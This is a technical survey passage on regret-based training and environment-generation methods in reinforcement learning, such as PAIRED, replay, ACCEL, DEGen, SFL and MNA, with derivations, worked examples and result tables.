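which is the extra cost of taking $a$ now and acting perfectly afterwards. A policy's regret is the sum of the gaps along its path, on average. The sum is exact because the $V^\star$ of each state on the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the policy's total cost and the best possible cost from the start remain. In the toll example, the first road has a gap of 1 + 10 − 2 = 9.

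Rigter and colleagues' algorithm handles the whole family as the robust Bellman equation does. In each state, it chooses the action with the smallest sum of gap and future regret when an adversary picks the worst environment for that step. They state that this is exact if the uncertainty is independent between states and actions, the same condition that makes the recursion exact for worst-case return. A small example contradicts this claim. A robot can take a direct path that costs 0 or 2.5, or walk at no cost to a junction with two doors, each of which costs 0 or 2. The three costs are independent. Walking to the junction and taking the first door is the better plan because its maximum regret is 2, compared with 2.5 for the direct path.

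The recursion selects the direct path. At the junction, it assigns the first door a regret of 2, based on an environment where the second door is free. At the start, it assigns the walk another 2, based on an environment where both doors cost 2 and the direct path is free. The total is 4, but the second door can't be free and cost 2 in the same environment. Independence prevents this problem for worst-case return, where each step involves only its own costs and transitions. A gap also contains $V^\star$, which depends on everything ahead. Regan and Boutilier had avoided a step-by-step recursion for a similar reason, that it gives the adversary too much power.

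Rigter and colleagues' remedy for dependent uncertainty also fixes this example. The agent commits to a plan for $n$ steps at a time, and the adversary has to keep the same environment for all of them. With $n = 2$, the robot compares complete routes and correctly chooses the junction. The computed regret is an upper bound on the true maximum, and doubling $n$ never increases the optimised bound. However, the number of states the agent can reach grows exponentially with $n$, and the solution time can grow exponentially in that number.

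They tested the method on medical treatment plans, a rescue task on a grid, and an underwater glider in the Norwegian Sea. The glider's departure time was unknown, so its plan had to handle twelve hourly forecasts of the currents. Longer plans lowered the maximum regret considerably, and CEMR did poorly in all three domains. With larger values of $n$, the method even beat the exact integer program, whose policies depend only on the current state, while the $n$-step plans also depend on time. Because a maximum over a sample can miss the worst member of the family, they also tested on 100 new environments per problem. The advantage held for the medical and rescue tasks but was less clear for the glider.

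### How close the approximations come

Lutz and colleagues search directly for the best deterministic, memoryless policy. Their algorithm repeatedly splits the set of possible policies into those that take a certain action in a certain state and those that do not. For each group, it solves every environment separately with the actions that remain. The largest loss this restriction causes in any environment is a lower bound on the maximum regret of any policy in the group, since one shared policy cannot do better than a separate policy for each environment. If the bound is no lower than the maximum regret of the best policy found so far, the algorithm discards the group.

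They compared this branch-and-bound search with the earlier methods on 13 problems, with five minutes for each. The maximum regrets on four of them were:

| Problem | States | Environments | Plan for the averaged environment | Best of the single-environment policies | CEMR | Three-step plans | Integer program | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 18 | 6 | 5.92 | 5.92 | 31.5 | 5.92 | 5.92 | 5.92 |
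| Cliff walking | 35 | 5 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Disaster rescue | 32 | 12 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Taxi | 501 | 6 | 35.4 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 38.9 | 21.3 | 12.5 |

Branch and bound had or tied for the lowest regret on 11 of the 13 problems and was within 0.01 of the integer program on the other two. It proved its answer optimal on nine problems, compared with three for the integer program. The comparison is less fair to the three-step plans because Lutz and colleagues ran every method with policies that ignore time, which removes the memory that Rigter and colleagues considered crucial to their results.

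On power management, every method except CEMR found an optimal policy, including the simple one that averages the environments and solves the resulting problem in under a second. On the disaster and taxi problems, every approximation had a maximum regret at least 40% above the optimum. A designer who uses an approximation cannot tell from its answer alone whether the policy is optimal or far from it.

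To calculate a policy's true maximum regret, a planner needs the best achievable return in every environment of the family. Solving each environment separately is practical for 12 ocean forecasts but not for every maze that fits on a 13-by-13 grid. PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, therefore trains a second agent and uses its return in place of the best achievable return.

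## Training agents on high-regret environments

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) trains three neural networks together. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to use later. The antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same environments, and the adversary builds those environments. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary chooses θ, for example by placing the walls and the goal of a maze.
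2. Both agents play several episodes in that environment.
3. The program estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the adversary and the antagonist to raise this estimate, and the protagonist to lower it.

The protagonist cannot affect the antagonist's return, so it can lower the regret estimate only by raising its own. Unsolvable mazes still give no regret, so the adversary's reward comes from mazes where the antagonist does better than the protagonist. Dennis and colleagues used the antagonist's best episode rather than its average because this made the estimate less noisy. If luck affects the outcome, though, a single episode can return more than any policy earns on average, so the estimate can exceed the true regret.

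### The easiest maze that the agent fails

PAIRED tends to produce a curriculum, a sequence of gradually harder environments, although the adversary has no built-in measure of a maze's difficulty. The curriculum comes from the reward for speed. With a limit of 250 steps, solving a maze in 20 steps gives a return of 0.93, and solving one in 200 steps gives 0.28. If the antagonist solves both mazes and the protagonist fails both, regret is 0.93 on the short maze and only 0.28 on the long one, so the adversary learns to build the short one. Once the protagonist solves short mazes quickly, regret on them falls to almost zero, and the adversary has to build longer ones.

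This argument requires a reward for efficiency. If every success returned 1, without discounting, all mazes that only the antagonist solves would give the same regret, and the adversary would gain nothing by starting with the easy ones. The maze experiments did reward speed, and in them only PAIRED kept generating mazes with longer solvable paths as training progressed.

### What the equilibrium theorem requires

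Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has the smallest possible maximum regret if the three networks are in a Nash equilibrium and the adversary and antagonist are jointly a best response to the protagonist, meaning that no joint change of environment and antagonist policy would raise the regret. The proof treats the adversary and antagonist as one player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist. This player can pick the worst environment and the best policy for it, so the most regret it can cause is the protagonist's true maximum regret. The protagonist's equilibrium strategy minimises that maximum.

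The joint condition is stronger than an ordinary equilibrium. In the table of four policies, suppose that both agents play A and the adversary plays θ1. Neither agent can improve on A's return of 100, and the adversary can't gain by moving to another environment, because two identical agents earn the same everywhere. All three are in equilibrium with an estimated regret of 0, yet A's true regret in θ2 is 60. To detect that regret, the adversary would have to switch to θ2 and the antagonist to D at the same time. Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues can show only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which is true here because both play A.

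PAIRED updates the networks separately and in small steps, so training doesn't enforce the joint condition. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues describe a failure in a car-racing simulator where the adversary draws closed tracks. The adversary found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist learned habits that failed even on simple tracks. The tracks became simpler over time, and the protagonist ended up worse than an agent trained on random tracks. When the antagonist is far from optimal, the difference between the two agents' returns shows which is better on a given track, but it may have little to do with how far the protagonist is from optimal driving.

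### Replaying random environments

Robust prioritised level replay has no antagonist and no trained adversary. It draws environments at random and keeps a buffer of those with the highest estimated regret, calculated from the agent's own episodes. In each round, the program makes a random choice between two steps:

- It draws a new random environment, runs the policy there without updating it, and estimates the regret. The environment enters the buffer if its score is high enough.
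- It picks an environment from the buffer, runs the policy, updates the policy on the result, and recalculates the score.

The original version of prioritised level replay also updated the policy on the new random environments. Jiang and colleagues removed those updates because of a theoretical result. They model training as a game with two teachers, one that always picks the environment with the highest regret and one that picks at random. Let $m$ be the share of training that comes from the first teacher, and suppose that all returns lie between $B^-$ and $B^+$. In equilibrium, the policy's maximum regret is then within

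$$2\,(B^+ - B^-)\,(1-m)$$

of the smallest possible. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half the training is on random environments, the bound is 1, which says nothing, because regret can never exceed 1. If all the training comes from the first teacher, the bound is 0.

The table of four policies shows why training on random environments can do harm. Suppose the random teacher draws environments with the table's probabilities. If the regret-maximising teacher supplies less than about 26% of the training, the agent does best by always playing A, whose maximum regret is 60. If it supplies more, the equilibrium is the mixture of A and C from the pure regret game, whose maximum regret is 23.1. A moderate amount of random training is therefore harmless here, but Jiang and colleagues prove that for every $m$, some families have a loss within a constant factor of the bound.

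Removing the random updates means training on less data. In the car-racing experiments, the robust version made half as many policy updates as the original and still drove better on unfamiliar tracks. This agrees with the theory, but again the reason may just be that high-regret environments are better practice.

The theorem assumes a teacher that always finds the environment with the highest true regret, and replay only approximates this. The usual rule, as Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, write it, gives environment $i$ in the buffer the probability

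$$P(i) = (1-\tau)\,\frac{(1/\mathrm{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\mathrm{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \tau\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}.$$

The environment with the highest score has rank 1. The current time is $c$, and $C_i$ is when the program last replayed environment $i$. The second term is there because scores go out of date as the policy changes. With common settings (a buffer of 8,000 environments, $\beta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.3$), the first term gives the top environment about 7% of the replays and the top 100 about 38%. Most of the training is therefore on environments whose estimated regret is high but not the highest.

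The buffer can also hold environments from a trained adversary. Jiang and colleagues did this in REPAIRED, where PAIRED's adversary proposes environments and both agents train only on replayed ones. Both teachers, the adversary and the replay mechanism, now maximise regret, so mixing them does not weaken the equilibrium guarantee, provided that the antagonist again achieves the best possible return. In car racing, replay only partly prevented PAIRED's collapse, and REPAIRED still did worse than domain randomisation.

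In the maze experiments, replay of random mazes reached the complexity of PAIRED's mazes in a fraction of the training steps. Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret may depend on only a few features of a maze, in which case random search finds high-regret mazes quickly. A trained adversary changes only gradually, so it may still be building mazes for an earlier version of the agent.

### Editing instead of starting again

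Unlike random search, ACCEL uses what earlier high-regret environments had in common. Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced it in 2022, adding a step to robust replay. After a replay round, the program copies some of the environments just replayed and makes small random edits, such as moving an object. It then runs the policy, without updating it, in the edited copies and adds those with high estimated regret to the buffer. The agent still trains only on replayed environments, so the reasoning about random updates applies to ACCEL too.

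Editing helps most when a small edit makes a small difference to difficulty. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto storage squares, an edit can add one box and one square. Most random Sokoban puzzles are impossible, because a single unreachable box makes a puzzle unsolvable. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which ACCEL had the highest solve rate on Sokoban.

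The same experiments show where edits are less useful. Mead and colleagues added a key and a locked door to the usual mazes. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, because another route leads to the goal. It learns to fetch the key in mazes where every route to the goal goes through the door. Adding one wall can close the last open route and make the key necessary. The difficulty then jumps, and there may be no series of slightly harder mazes for the edits to follow.

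### Why trained generators fell behind

Trained adversaries like PAIRED's have done worse than replay in practice, although they should have an advantage as environments grow and useful ones become rarer in a random sample. Mead and colleagues give two main reasons. First, the adversary places dozens of objects before the agent takes its first step, then receives a single score at the end. It must learn from that score which placements mattered, and walls in parts of the maze that the agent never saw add noise because they had no effect on the score. Second, trained adversaries tend to keep building similar mazes. In ordinary mazes without keys, agents trained by an adversary of this kind succeeded in 34% of attempts on eight hand-designed test mazes, compared with 76% for domain randomisation and 92% for replay with the same regret estimate.

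DEGen builds the maze while the agent explores it. Each episode starts with the agent at a random place in a grid whose cells are all undecided. The agent sees a 5-by-5 square in front of it, and before each move the generator makes every undecided cell in that square a wall, an empty space, the goal, the key or the door. Cells don't change once filled. At the end of the episode, the program updates both networks.

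The generator's reward can now arrive along the way. Let $G_t$ be the agent's estimated regret at step $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps. If the generator's $k$-th action comes just before the agent's step $n_k$, its reward is

$$r_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=n_k}^{n_{k+1}-1} G_t.$$

These rewards add up to the score that the whole maze would have received, so the generator's aim is the same. But the generator is now rewarded for a wall that confuses the agent within a few steps of that confusion. It also makes no decisions about cells that the agent never sees, and the agent's randomness makes the mazes more varied.

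Mead and colleagues trained agents in key mazes of three sizes and always tested them on the same eight hand-designed mazes. All three methods used the same regret estimate. The average solve rates over eight runs were:

| Size of training mazes | DEGen | Replay | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 17 × 17 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| 21 × 21 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

DEGen has a clear advantage at the largest size, 21 × 21, but only ties with replay at 17 × 17, where it solved 23% of attempts on one test maze against replay's 69%. Agents at the two larger sizes trained for half as many updates, so size alone may not explain the drop from the first row to the second. At each size, all methods had the same number of agent updates, but a DEGen run takes about four times as long as a replay run. With equal computing time, replay might close part of the gap at 21 × 21.

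DEGen also changes the game that the equilibrium theorem describes. In PAIRED, the adversary fixes the maze before the episode starts, whereas DEGen's generator can respond to where the agent goes. If an agent picks the left or right corridor at random, PAIRED's adversary must place the goal without knowing which it will pick, while DEGen's generator can leave the chosen corridor empty and put the goal in the other one. An agent can no longer protect itself by randomising, so the protagonist's guarantee does not carry over directly. DEGen also requires knowing which parameters determine what the agent is about to see. These are easy to identify in a grid but much harder in a 3D game or on a real robot, and Mead and colleagues suggest that a learned world model might eventually identify them.

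### Does training converge?

The theorems so far describe an equilibrium but don't show that training reaches one. In the table of four policies, if each side always switches to its best response, the agent alternates between A and D forever and never tries C.

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) argues that PAIRED is unlikely to reach equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues analysed a game with a finite list of deterministic policies, but PAIRED adjusts the weights of neural networks that act partly at random. The objective is therefore neither convex in the agent's weights nor concave in the adversary's, and optimisation theory offers few guarantees for such problems.

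Their method, NCC, replaces the adversary network with a list of $N$ environments and a probability $y_i$ for each. The agent's weights $x$ and the probabilities solve

$$\min_x \max_y \;\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\mathrm{Regret}_i(\pi_x) \;+\; \kappa H(y), \qquad H(y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \ln y_i.$$

The entropy $H(y)$ is largest when all environments are equally likely, and $\kappa$ sets its weight. Without the entropy term, the best response puts all the probability on the environment with the most regret, so a tiny change in the policy can move all of it to another environment. With the term, the best response gives each environment a probability proportional to $e^{\mathrm{Regret}_i/\kappa}$, which changes smoothly with the policy. Against the equilibrium mixture of A and C, for example, $\kappa = 10$ gives probabilities of about 46% on θ1, 46% on θ2 and 9% on θ3.

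In each round, the program samples training environments from $y$, estimates the policy's regret in every environment on the list, and takes one small gradient step on the policy. It also takes a larger step on $y$ and adjusts the result so that the probabilities still add up to 1. This difference in step size keeps $y$ close to the best response while the policy changes slowly.

Monette and colleagues prove that, for any chosen $\epsilon$, a long enough run will at some point reach policy weights where the slope of the worst-case objective is smaller than $\epsilon$. The number of rounds needed grows at most in proportion to $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving $\epsilon$ can take 16 times as many. This is the first convergence guarantee for unsupervised environment design. A small slope means that no small change to the weights would help much, but a quite different policy could still have far less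 regret. The guarantee also applies only to the best policy of the run, which may not be the last.

Entropy also changes the objective to a smoothed maximum, which can exceed the true maximum regret by up to $\kappa \ln N$. With the settings for regret in mazes, $\kappa = 0.032$ and $N = 4{,}000$, this is about 0.27 on a scale where returns run from 0 to 1. An exact solution to the smoothed problem could therefore have a maximum regret about 0.27 above the smallest possible. There is no guarantee for mazes that are not on the list.

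The proof has further conditions, and the experiments drop most of them because performance was better without them. The table compares four conditions with the experiments in mazes, in XLand-Minigrid (a harder set of grid tasks) and in Craftax (a survival game with fighting and crafting):

| Condition | Mazes | XLand-Minigrid | Craftax |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of environments stays fixed | No | No | Yes |
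| The adversary's score is regret or negative return | Yes, in one version | Not in the best version | Not in the best version |
| Entropy has a constant positive weight | Yes | No, the weight is 0 | No, it shrinks |
| Each round takes one plain gradient step on the policy | No | No | No |

In mazes, where the program can compute the best achievable return, the version with true regret was clearly the most robust on the hardest solvable mazes, which is some evidence for the objective. In XLand-Minigrid, NCC beat earlier methods only when the adversary maximised learnability, a score based on how often the agent succeeds. The game is then no longer zero-sum, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. These results still support the algorithm's way of adjusting probabilities.

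### Pairing tasks with environments, and writing environments as code

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) varies both the task and the layout, whereas a maze generator varies only the layout. Its method, ATLAS, describes each task, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square", as a small state machine in which each event moves the machine one state closer to completion. The agent receives the machine as an input that specifies what to do. Randomly paired tasks and layouts are seldom solvable. For example, the task may require a red door when the layout has no doors.

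ATLAS applies robust replay and ACCEL to pairs of layouts and tasks. Edits can change either one, and one type of edit turns a failed attempt into a new problem. If the agent completes two stages out of four, the edit can create an easier problem that ends after the second stage, or one that starts from the point the agent reached. Agents trained with domain randomisation solved almost none of a large random sample of problems, while those trained with replay or ACCEL solved far more. ACCEL learned faster than replay early on and did better on the hardest problems. It did well even when training started from single rooms with one object and one-stage tasks, so all the complexity came from edits. The equilibrium argument for replay does not depend on what θ describes, so it also applies to pairs, but the same gap between estimated and true regret remains.

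DiCode, the method of Mitsides and colleagues, uses a language model to write environments for Craftax as Python programs. A program can set the terrain, the agent's starting equipment, the rules of combat and the goal. The training loop works as follows:

1. The program selects a "parent" environment that the agent solves at least half the time and whose existing variants are all still too hard. Among these, it favours high learnability.
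2. The language model reads the parent's description and the agent's success rates, describes a new variant, and then writes the code for it.
3. A short trial run filters out code that fails.
4. The agent trains on a mixture of new environments, replayed ones and the original game, which always makes up 20% of the batch.

After two billion steps, DiCode agents had a mean return of 48.55 in unseen Craftax worlds. The best alternative, ordinary training on the game with no curriculum, reached 41.59. The replay methods in this comparison could vary only the random seed that determines the terrain, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of a richer family of environments than for the rule for selecting from it. Further tests support this reading. The return fell to 42.82 when the language model could set only the goal, but only to 46.44 when parents were chosen at random. Feedback also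 mattered, since the return fell to 41.12 when the language model saw neither the parent nor the agent's results.

None of the equilibrium theorems covers DiCode, because it selects environments by learnability instead of regret, the set of possible programs has no clear boundary, and it aims for a high average return in one game. Mitsides and colleagues also point out a weakness in the learnability score. If success in an environment depends mostly on chance, the agent may keep winning about half the time however long it trains, and DiCode will keep selecting that environment although there is nothing left to learn.

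## Can regret be estimated well enough to train on?

Every method that trains on high-regret environments needs the best achievable return in each one. In an ordinary maze, a path-finding program can compute it, because the shortest route determines the highest reward. For a walking robot or a survival game, the only general way to find it is to train a separate agent to mastery in each environment, and a replay buffer may hold thousands of environments.

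PAIRED trains one antagonist for all environments, which takes less computation but estimates regret less accurately. Mead and colleagues tested it in mazes with a key and a locked door. The antagonist learns from the same mazes as the protagonist, so if neither has learned to use the key, both fail in mazes that require it, and the estimated regret is zero. The adversary then gets no reward for building such mazes, and neither agent gets the practice it needs. In test mazes that required the key, the protagonist did extremely poorly.

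Replay methods estimate regret from the agent's own episodes. The two usual scores are positive value loss (PVL) and maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC). *TABX* (2026), a simulator for battles between teams of agents, still provides only these two for its regret-based methods.

### Two scores from the agent's own episodes

Both scores use a value function $V$, a network that trains alongside the policy and predicts the return from the current point of an episode onwards. PVL measures how far results exceed these predictions. For an episode of $T$ steps,

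$$\mathrm{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\max\left(\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k,\; 0\right), \qquad \delta_k = r_k + \gamma V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k).$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the prediction error at step $k$, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later errors. If $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, the inner sum is the reward collected from step $t$ onwards minus the prediction $V(s_t)$.

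PVL compares the predictions with the results of the current policy, which may itself be poor. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MaxMC as a way to reduce this bias. It uses $R_{\max}$, the highest return that the agent has ever had in the environment:

$$\mathrm{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\right).$$

Suppose a robot usually walks the same three-step route in two mazes that look alike until the last step. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The value function predicts 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after the first step and 0.2 after the second. In the easy maze, the goal is around the final corner and the robot always succeeds. In the hard maze, the goal is somewhere else and this route fails. With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ equal to 1, an episode on this route has these scores:

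| Maze and past results | True regret | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, always solved | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hard maze, solved one time in ten | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hard maze, never solved | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the easy maze, the final reward of 1 exceeds the three predictions by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, so PVL is 0.5. In the hard maze, the reward of 0 is below every prediction, so PVL is 0. PVL therefore ranks the maze the robot has mastered above the one it fails. MaxMC gives the same score to the easy maze and the hard maze with one success in ten, because $R_{\max}$ is 1 in both. MaxMC ranks the maze the robot has never solved last, although regret is highest there.

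Better predictions would remove most of these errors. If $V$ always equalled the robot's true success rate $p$ in the maze, MaxMC would equal the true regret, $1-p$, in any maze the robot has solved at least once. PVL would average $p(1-p)$, because the result would exceed the prediction by $1-p$ in a fraction $p$ of episodes. But the value network usually receives only the agent's limited observations, so it must give the same prediction for mazes that look alike.

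### How the scores behave in practice

Rutherford and colleagues tested both scores in JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot steers towards a goal using laser range readings. They ran their best agent trained with replay and MaxMC in random environments and collected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the agent again in each, with ten parallel runs of 512 steps, and compared the average scores with the success rate $p$ and with $p(1-p)$, which they call learnability.

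MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight positive correlation with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that environments the agent had already mastered often scored as high as useful ones. In solvable environments, regret measured by success is $1-p$, where $p$ is the success rate, so a good regret score should fall as the success rate rises. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value network is the cause, because predicting the return from a few laser readings is hard. Their summary that the usual scores follow success rate instead of regret is somewhat stronger than this test supports, because it used one agent in one simulator and the environments with the lowest success rates may include unsolvable ones, where a low score is correct.

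The contents of the replay buffers are clearer evidence. Averaged over training, agents solved 84% of attempts in the environments stored by replay with MaxMC, and 97% in those stored by ACCEL with the same score. Mean learnability was 0.02 and 0.01 respectively, out of a possible 0.25. A random sample of environments also had a mean learnability of 0.01, with a mean success rate of 69%. Selecting environments by score had excluded many that agents failed, but agents had little left to learn from most of those that were stored.

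### Sampling for learnability

Rutherford and colleagues replaced the regret estimate with learnability itself. Their method, sampling for learnability (SFL), repeats three steps, here with the JaxNav settings:

1. Draw 5,000 random environments and run the current policy in each for 2,000 steps, without updating it.
2. Calculate $p(1-p)$ for each environment and keep the 100 with the highest scores.
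3. Update the policy 50 times on environments drawn from this list, then start again.

In ordinary mazes, half of each training batch is still random. When the agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, the score $p(1-p)$ roughly measures expected progress, because the success rate $p$ is the chance that an episode contains a success to learn from and $1-p$ is the room for improvement. The score is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and 0 for mazes that the agent always or never solves. SFL therefore filters out unsolvable environments without a path-finding program.

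Excluding the two extremes explains only part of the benefit. When Rutherford and colleagues gave every environment with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 the same score, agents did worse than with $p(1-p)$ but still beat every regret-based method tested in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. A score that peaked at a success rate of 99% did poorly in JaxNav, although it too was 0 at both extremes. Replacing MaxMC with learnability as the score improved both replay and ACCEL, while SFL did worse with PVL as its score. These swaps are good evidence that the regret-based methods had done worse more because of their scores than because of the rest of the training procedure.

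### Testing on the hardest solvable environments

Most earlier papers tested agents on a few hand-designed mazes, which gives little information about an agent's worst results across the family. Rutherford and colleagues instead draw 10,000 random solvable environments, run the agent for 10 episodes in each, and select the fraction $\alpha$ with the lowest success rates. They then run the agent again in those environments and report only the new success rate. This estimates CVaR, with success in place of return.

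The second set of runs is meant to avoid selection bias. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time in every environment. With ten runs in each, it will by chance succeed six times or fewer in about 1.3% of environments. The worst 1% would then have a measured success rate of about 58%, even though they are no harder than the others. New runs in them would give about 90%. The new runs can still slightly overestimate the agent's success rate in the hardest 1%, because some environments selected through bad luck take the places of harder ones.

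The test is also fair to regret-based methods. Every environment in it can be solved, so a policy's regret is highest where its success rate is lowest.

SFL did well in all four domains. With one robot in JaxNav, all methods had similar average success over the whole sample, but SFL was better over a wide range of smaller $\alpha$. With four robots, it beat every regret-based method on both hand-designed maps and 100 random ones. In ordinary mazes, most methods tied on the hand-designed test, but SFL was clearly ahead on the hardest random mazes. In XLand-Minigrid, it beat replay and domain randomisation on the hardest tasks and on average return.

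Most of the comparisons gave each method the same computing time, to account for SFL's extra episodes. The four-robot comparison instead gave each method the same number of updates, and an SFL run took about 25 hours, against 18 for ACCEL. But Rutherford and colleagues used fewer runs to tune SFL for JaxNav (60) than to tune replay (90) or ACCEL (270). SFL's advantage also depended on difficulty, since all the methods did about equally well in mazes with at most 30 walls instead of 60.

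### Training on nearly perfect regret scores

To separate the regret objective from errors in estimating it, Rutherford and colleagues also ran SFL's procedure in JaxNav using only solvable environments and the score $1-p$, which is close to true regret in that setting. This was the only alternative to match SFL on both the hardest random environments and the hand-designed ones. The same score did poorly when they left unsolvable environments in, because the agent kept training where no policy could succeed.

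The first result supports regret, since a good enough estimate made it competitive. The second is weaker evidence against regret than it seems. In an unsolvable environment, true regret is 0, but $1-p$ is 1. Without the filter, the program was therefore selecting the environments with the lowest success rate, which is the worst-case objective, and it failed as that objective usually does, by choosing unsolvable environments. The regret version still had a practical disadvantage, because it needed both SFL's extra episodes and a check for solvability to match a score that needs no check.

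High regret also doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn. If an agent never reaches the goal of a solvable maze and earns nothing for getting closer, its regret is at its highest, but every episode has a return of 0. JaxNav gives small rewards for moving towards the goal, which may be why training on $1-p$ worked there. In another test, a score that approximates regret but is 0 for never-solved environments did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but struggled in XLand-Minigrid.

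In ordinary mazes, the evidence is more favourable to regret. NCC, the method of Monette and colleagues, was most robust there when it used true regret as its score. They suggest this is because the game is then zero-sum. Learnability may speed up learning but produce a less robust final policy.

### Maximised negative advantage

Mead and colleagues keep regret as the goal and improve the estimate. Their score, maximised negative advantage (MNA), uses the fact that an agent may reach a promising position and then waste it. Suppose that the environment is deterministic, so repeating the same actions leads to the same states. Another policy could then copy the first $k$ actions of an episode and follow the current policy from there. Its return would be the rewards from those $k$ steps plus the discounted value of the state it reaches. The best achievable return is at least as high as the best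 of these combinations,

$$V^{\max}(s_0) = \max_{0 \le k \le T}\left\{\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j r_j + \gamma^k V(s_k)\right\}.$$

If $V$ is the true value function, the current policy's expected return is $V(s_0)$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{Regret} \;\ge\; V^{\max}(s_0) - V(s_0).$$

On the failed route in the hard maze, $V^{\max}(s_0)$ is the largest of 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so the formula gives $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$. In the easy maze it gives $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, although the true regret is 0. The bound fails there because the value network predicts 0.5 for a maze that the robot always solves.

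The score used in training reduces this problem by subtracting what the agent went on to achieve. At step $t$, looking $n$ steps ahead, the estimate is

$$G_t^{(n)} = V_n^{\max}(s_t) - \left(\sum_{k=t}^{t+n-1}\gamma^{k-t} r_k + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})\right),$$

where $V_n^{\max}$ is the same maximum over the next $n$ steps. MNA averages this over $n$, with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^n$, and then over all steps of the episode. With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ equal to 1, the estimates at the three steps in the hard maze are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, for a score of 0.6. The score in the easy maze is 0. This is the right order, but it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound on regret.

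MNA differs from PVL mostly because of errors in the value network. If the predictions were correct, good and bad surprises would cancel out on average, so it would matter little which kind a score measured. But when the network has to give several mazes the same prediction, the mazes that are easier than they look produce good surprises, so PVL selects them, while the harder ones produce bad surprises and are selected by MNA.

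Predictions that are too high can also give an unsolvable maze a high MNA score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to 0 for any environment that the agent has never solved. The agent has never solved the hard maze, so this rule lowers that maze's score from 0.6 to 0, although its true regret is 1.

They compared the scores in ordinary mazes, in key mazes and in Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. The average solve rates on hand-designed tests over eight runs were:

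| Training method | Ordinary mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| SFL | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Replay with PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Replay with MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Replay with MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ACCEL with MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |

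The largest gain is in key mazes, where replay did much worse than training on random mazes when it used PVL or MaxMC, and much better when it used MNA. Few random key mazes require the key, and a score that is higher when the agent succeeds can keep those few out of the buffer. A good score matters even more for a trained generator such as DEGen, which builds the maze as the agent explores. With PVL or MaxMC, DEGen did no better than domain randomisation.

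The order is reversed for ACCEL in Sokoban, where it solved 51% of attempts with MaxMC and 21% with MNA. Mead and colleagues suggest that a high proportion of the solvable random puzzles are already difficult, so selecting the hardest ones is less useful. MNA is therefore not a better score in every domain, even though its derivation is not specific to mazes.

SFL's poor result in Sokoban calls for some caution because its settings came from the ordinary mazes. Half of its training was therefore still on random environments, and most random Sokoban puzzles are impossible. For key mazes, Mead and colleagues give a more general explanation, that learnability depends only on the outcome of an episode and not on what happened along the way.

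### Other ways to correct the estimate

*TRACED* (2025) keeps PVL and adds a term for how badly a learned model predicts the next state. The reasoning is that PVL accounts only for errors in predicting value, while an agent may also do badly because it has not learned how the environment behaves. If $\mathrm{ATPL}$ is the average prediction loss of the transition model, the new estimate is $\mathrm{PVL} + a\,\mathrm{ATPL}$. The paper states that its error is at most

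$$C_0 + |L - a|\,\mathrm{ATPL},$$

compared with $C_0 + L\,\mathrm{ATPL}$ for PVL alone, where $C_0$ and $L$ are constants. Choosing $a = L$ would remove the second part. The designer doesn't know $L$, however, and the argument rests on an upper limit for the part of regret that PVL misses. Where the missing part is much smaller than this limit, the correction overshoots and can make the estimate worse.

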